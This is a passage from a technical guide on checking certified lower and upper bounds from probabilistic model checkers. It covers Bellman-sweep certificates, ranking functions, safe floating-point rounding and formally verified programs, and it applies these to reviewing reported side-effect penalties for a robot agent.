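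Comparing several tools doesn't always reveal an error, because they can share a weakness. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) presents a small model in which the agent reaches the target with probability ½, or through three one-in-a-million events in a row. The true probability is therefore ½ + 10⁻¹⁸. PRISM, Storm and mcsta all wrongly reported that it is at most ½, even with sound methods (in PRISM's case, only at a requested precision of 10⁻¹² or finer). The lower and upper bounds from mcsta were both 0.5, which excludes the true value.

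The table shows which remedy deals with which error.

| Source of error | Certificate checked in exact arithmetic | Directed rounding | Formally verified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | yes | no | yes, in the verified part |
| Unsound shortcut | yes | no | yes, in the verified part |
| Rounding | yes | yes | yes, if the proof covers floating-point numbers |
| Faulty external solver | yes | no | only if the program checks the solver's answer |
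| Wrong model | no | no | no |

### One sweep checks a discounted bound

Suppose a program reports that R(Floor;Shelf) is between 0.79 and 0.80 at γ_r = 0.9. Both vectors contain 1 for Shelf and 0 for Broken. The checker sweeps each vector once:

Upper: 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.80) = 0.792, which is at most 0.80.

Lower: 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.79) = 0.7911, which is at least 0.79.

Waiting gives less than lifting in both cases, and the entries for Shelf and Broken stay the same. The sweep raises no entry of the upper vector and lowers no entry of the lower vector, which proves both bounds.

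If one Bellman sweep doesn't raise any entry of the upper vector, later sweeps can't either, because the Bellman operator is monotone. The sweeps converge to the exact values, so those values can't lie above the upper vector. The same argument with the inequalities reversed applies to the lower vector. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) gives a computer-checked proof of the convergence for discounted rewards.

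The check does not depend on how the program found the vectors, which can come from a neural network or a linear programming solver. The constraints of the linear program for reachability are equivalent to the condition that a sweep raises no entry, so any solution that satisfies them exactly is an upper bound, even if the solver stopped before finding the smallest one.

The check also covers the earlier graph search. Suppose the program wrongly sets a state's upper entry to 0 even though the agent can reach the target from there. Then some state on the way to the target has entry 0 and an action that may lead to a state with a positive entry. The sweep raises the entry of that state, which exposes the mistake.

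For bounds from an abstraction, the checker can give every original state the bounds of its block and sweep the original model once, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the program that built the blocks. If the game's own updates don't decrease the lower block values or increase the upper ones, the expanded vectors also pass this check.

#### When the check fails

A failed check doesn't prove that a bound is false. The entries 0.80 for Floor and 0.5 for Broken are both true upper bounds, but the sweep raises Floor to 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.08 + 0.05) = 0.837, so the check fails. The program then has to lower the entry for Broken or supply a larger one for Floor.

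Small failures are easy to repair when γ_r is below 1. If the sweep lowers entries of the lower vector by at most e, subtracting e/(1−γ_r) from every entry except the target's, and replacing any negative result with 0, gives a vector that passes. For example, 0.7913 is too high to be a lower bound on R(Floor;Shelf). The sweep lowers it to 0.791217, so e is 0.000083. Subtracting 0.00083 gives 0.79047, which the sweep raises to about 0.7911. Adding e/(1−γ_r) repairs an upper vector in the same way, with entries capped at 1 for reachability.

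#### Intervals and auxiliary rewards

For an interval MDP, the checker uses the pessimistic update for the lower vector and the optimistic update for the upper vector. With the earlier intervals for "lift", the lower bound of 0.69 and the upper bound of 0.85 on R(Floor;Shelf) both pass, because the updates give 0.6921 and 0.84825.

For auxiliary values, the update includes the reward. The MacQueen–Porteus bounds always pass the check in exact arithmetic, so a program that uses them gets its certificates without extra work.

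### A ranking function for undiscounted lower bounds

At γ_r = 1, the upper check still works, by the argument already given for optimistic value iteration.

The lower check fails because the robot can wait in Floor without ever lifting the object. If the lower vector contains 1 for Floor, waiting gives 1 again, so the sweep doesn't lower the entry. The checker would then accept 1 as a lower bound on the probability that the object gets back to the shelf, although the true probability is 8/9.

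Chatterjee and colleagues solve this with a ranking function, which gives each state a number r(x), possibly infinite. An action is suitable in state x if the average of the claimed bounds over its next states is at least the claimed bound for x. The checker then tests three conditions:

1. A sweep lowers no entry of the lower vector.
2. The target has rank 0. Every other state with a finite rank has a suitable action that may lead to a state of lower rank.
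3. Every state with a positive claimed bound has a finite rank.

A finite rank therefore limits the length of some path to the target that uses only suitable actions. The table below applies the conditions to three claims about Floor, with Broken set to 0.

| Claimed lower bound | Value of waiting | Value of lifting | Suitable actions | Smallest possible rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | wait | infinite | rejected |
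| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.89 | wait | infinite | rejected |
| 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.8888 | wait, lift | 1 | accepted |

To see why the conditions are enough, let the agent always take a suitable action that may lower the rank. The average claimed bound then never falls along the run. From any state with finite rank, the agent has a positive chance of reaching the target, so it can't keep visiting such states forever without reaching the target. In the long run, the agent is either at the target, where the bound is 1, or among states of infinite rank, where the bound is 0. The average of these final bounds is the probability of reaching the target, which is therefore at least the bound claimed at the start.

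The ranking function also handles larger end components. In the example where the robot can push the object under a table and back, a value of 1 for both places passes the sweep. But then only pushing is suitable, so neither place can have a finite rank, and the checker rejects the claim. With 0.888 for both, lifting is suitable in the open and pushing under the table, which gives ranks 1 and 2.

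The checker works on the original model, so it doesn't have to collapse end components or rely on code that does. Bugs in such code were a likely cause of wrong results from mcsta's sound methods in the benchmark comparison described earlier. The program that produces the certificate can find the ranks by searching backwards from the target through suitable actions.

#### Interval models and several objectives

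Chatterjee and colleagues leave stochastic games to future work, so they do not cover the pessimistic values of interval models at γ_r = 1. We can adapt the ranking function by testing suitability against the worst feasible distribution and counting a next state in condition 2 only if the lower limit on its probability is positive.

The earlier robot succeeds with probability 0.4 from A and 0.8 from B. If the claimed value for A is 0.8, moving is the only suitable action there. If the lower limit on the probability that the move reaches B is 0, A has infinite rank and the checker correctly rejects the claim. If the limit is 0.001, A has rank 2 and the checker correctly accepts the claim.

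*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certification to queries with several objectives, which relative reachability doesn't need.

#### Using the published checker with discounting

The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues are for undiscounted problems, but a reviewer can use them for discounted reachability by changing the model. The reviewer adds a dead end that the agent enters with probability 1−γ_r at every step, and multiplies the original transition probabilities by γ_r. The probability of reaching the target in the new model is the discounted reachability in the original.

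### How many results passed, and the extra cost

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 combinations of a model and a property, mostly from the public benchmark collection. Each run had 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory, and the two bounds had to agree to within a relative difference of 10⁻⁶. They obtained valid certificates for 396 combinations, using either exact policy iteration or a modified form of interval iteration. Neither method was best on all models.

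Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. In exact arithmetic every lower vector would pass, but a computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. If it rounds an entry up near the end of the computation, when the true increases are tiny, the next exact sweep may lower the entry.

Two changes helped. The program can round in a safe direction, as explained below, or it can mix each new value with the old one:

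new value = g × old value + (1−g) × result of the sweep.

This slows convergence but keeps the values moving strictly in one direction, which leaves room for small rounding errors. The best version of interval iteration combined safe rounding with g = 0.05.

Producing certificates typically took up to twice as long as ordinary exact policy iteration, and about 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out for models with more than ten million.

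Chatterjee and colleagues also wrote a checker and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof with a small trusted core. Their public *Artifact* (2025) contains the checker and its proofs. The checker needs a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million. Most of this time currently goes into reading the files. The proofs don't cover the code that reads and writes the files, or the step that builds the model from a higher-level description.

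Checking certificates also helped the developers find and fix bugs in their new code, and a reviewer can expect a similar benefit when a team first produces certificates.

#### The cost for all targets

Relative reachability needs one pair of vectors for every target. In the model with 10,000 states and 150,000 transitions, one sweep of both vectors for all targets takes 3 × 10⁹ operations. Computing the vectors at γ_r = 0.996 takes up to 1,149 times as many operations. Exact fractions are slower than floating-point numbers, but they are practical here because they don't grow very long in a single sweep.

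Running the published checker separately for each target would be slow. At three seconds per run, 10,000 targets would take more than eight hours, most of it spent rereading the same model. A checker for side-effect penalties should read the model once and then check all the targets.

### Rounding in a safe direction

A program that has no certificate can still avoid rounding errors. Processors that follow the common standard for floating-point arithmetic can round every result down or every result up. Hartmanns uses this to keep interval iteration sound:

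- For the lower vector, every addition and multiplication rounds down. For the upper vector, they round up.
- The program stores each transition probability as an exact fraction and converts it twice, rounding down for the lower vector and up for the upper one. Even 0.1 has no exact binary form.
- The program returns both ends of the interval instead of the midpoint.

A discounted computation must treat γ_r the same way as the transition probabilities. The final penalty also needs safe rounding, since computing it involves adding and dividing many numbers.

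Safe rounding can keep the gap between the two vectors wider than the user requested, because neither vector changes once the remaining improvement is smaller than the rounding. The program must detect this and return the wider interval.

The extra running time from safe rounding depends on the processor. On 31 benchmark problems, safe rounding roughly doubled the time on an Intel laptop when the program switched the rounding direction before every update. It added almost no time with AVX-512, a newer set of instructions that specify the rounding direction in each operation. On older processors, a program can update the whole lower vector and then the whole upper vector, which requires only two switches per sweep. This removed nearly all the overhead of safe rounding, although the changed order made some computations up to twice as slow.

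Many programming languages don't let a program change the rounding direction. Hartmanns lists Java, C# and Python as examples, and warns that even C compilers may rearrange calculations in ways that undo the change.

For discounted reachability, it is often enough to use a simpler remedy and widen each bound slightly. With double-precision numbers and three outcomes per action, one update introduces a rounding error of less than 10⁻¹⁵. By the same sum as in the γδ/(1−γ) rule, the errors from all sweeps add up to at most 250 × 10⁻¹⁵ at γ_r = 0.996, so widening each bound by 10⁻¹² covers them. Without discounting, there is no such general limit on the accumulated error.

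### Formally verified programs

Researchers can prove that the program is correct instead of checking each result. Kohlen and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL to do this for undiscounted interval iteration with safe rounding. Their proof connects the mathematical definition of an MDP to low-level code that can be compiled.

By the main theorem, the two numbers returned for each state are a lower and an upper bound on its reachability probability, however many sweeps the program has made. The theorem applies to well-formed models whose end components have already been collapsed. Kohlen and colleagues also proved that the two bounds converge to the same value if the program calculates with real numbers. They did not prove this for floating-point numbers, because safe rounding may leave a gap.

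The verified code reached a precision of 10⁻⁶ on all 49 benchmark problems tested, which had between one million and 100 million states. Its running times matched those of two unverified versions in mcsta, one with ordinary rounding and one with safe rounding, so formal verification no longer has to make this step slower. It used about 20% more memory than the version with ordinary rounding, probably because of how mcsta calls outside code.

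Other parts of the tool remained unverified, including the code that reads the model, collapses end components and converts probabilities to floating-point numbers. Kohlen's *Artifact to the paper "A Fast and Verified Probabilistic Model Checking Pipeline"* (2025) adds verified preprocessing for minimal reachability probabilities. Relative reachability needs maximal probabilities, whose preprocessing is more complicated because the agent may do better by leaving an end component.

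For auxiliary rewards, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified value iteration and policy iteration with discounting. In the process, they corrected a mistake in a textbook proof about in-place updates. Their programs use exact arithmetic, which is slow, so they also tried running every sweep except the last in unverified code and only the last in the verified program. This was much faster and kept the guarantee.

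External solvers can be handled the same way. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) describes a verified program that checks solutions of linear programs and can process tens of thousands of constraints. The model with 10,000 states and five actions per state is about this size, with 50,000 constraints for each target.

Certificates are usually better for a reported penalty because the developers can change their solver without invalidating a proof, and the reviewer needs to trust only the checker. A verified program is more convenient when an agent must compute many penalties while it runs and nobody will inspect them individually.

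### What to ask for when someone reports a bound

A reviewer can't check a bound given only as a number, such as "the penalty of this action is at most 0.04", and should ask for the following.

1. The model file, with all states, actions and exact transition probabilities. *UMB* (2026) presents a common binary format for explicit models that many tools support. It can't yet store policies or the properties to be checked, so the remaining items need separate documentation.

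2. The discount factor, γ_r or γ, as an exact number. A checker that uses 0.99 where the limit refers to 0.9 would confirm a penalty of 0.040 for "place" instead of 0.070.

3. The baseline state and the exact form of the penalty. The reviewer needs to know whether gains count, and whether a random action gets the average of the penalties or the penalty of the averages.

4. The targets left out. Each omitted target may have a loss of up to 1, so leaving out 500 of 10,000 can add 0.05 to the upper bound. The developer may leave out a target that is unreachable from the baseline state, but should prove this with an upper vector that has 0 there. If the developer sampled the targets, the result is a confidence statement and should say so.

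5. The source of the probabilities or intervals. For measured values, this includes the number of trials, the confidence level and any assumption that an action works the same way in different states. A certificate proves a claim about the model and not about the world. Suppose the file says that lifting succeeds 80% of the time and breaks the object 10% of the time, but the real figures are 70% and 20%. The certificate for R(Floor;Shelf) ≥ 0.79 remains valid, while the true value is 0.692.

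6. A certificate for each target or auxiliary reward. It consists of a lower and an upper vector, plus the ranks if γ_r = 1. If the developer inferred some bounds from landmarks, the reviewer needs the certificates for those landmarks and the formula used. A short program should then recompute the penalty from the certified bounds in exact arithmetic.

7. The total storage. For 10,000 states, the two vectors for all targets take 1.6 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. For a million states, they take 16 terabytes.

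Storing each entry as a four-byte fraction halves these figures. Rounding the entries can make a valid vector fail the check. With discounting, the repair described above fixes this, and at γ_r = 0.996 it widens each bound by less than 10⁻⁷.

If the files are still too large, the reviewer can check a random sample. The developer first reports an interval for the loss of every target, which takes only two numbers per target. The reviewer then picks 459 targets at random and asks for their certificates. If 1% or more of the reported intervals were wrong, the sample would include a wrong one with a probability of at least 99%. If all 459 pass, the reviewer can add 0.01 to the upper bound on the penalty to allow for errors the sample might have missed. The result then holds with 99% confidence instead of certainty.
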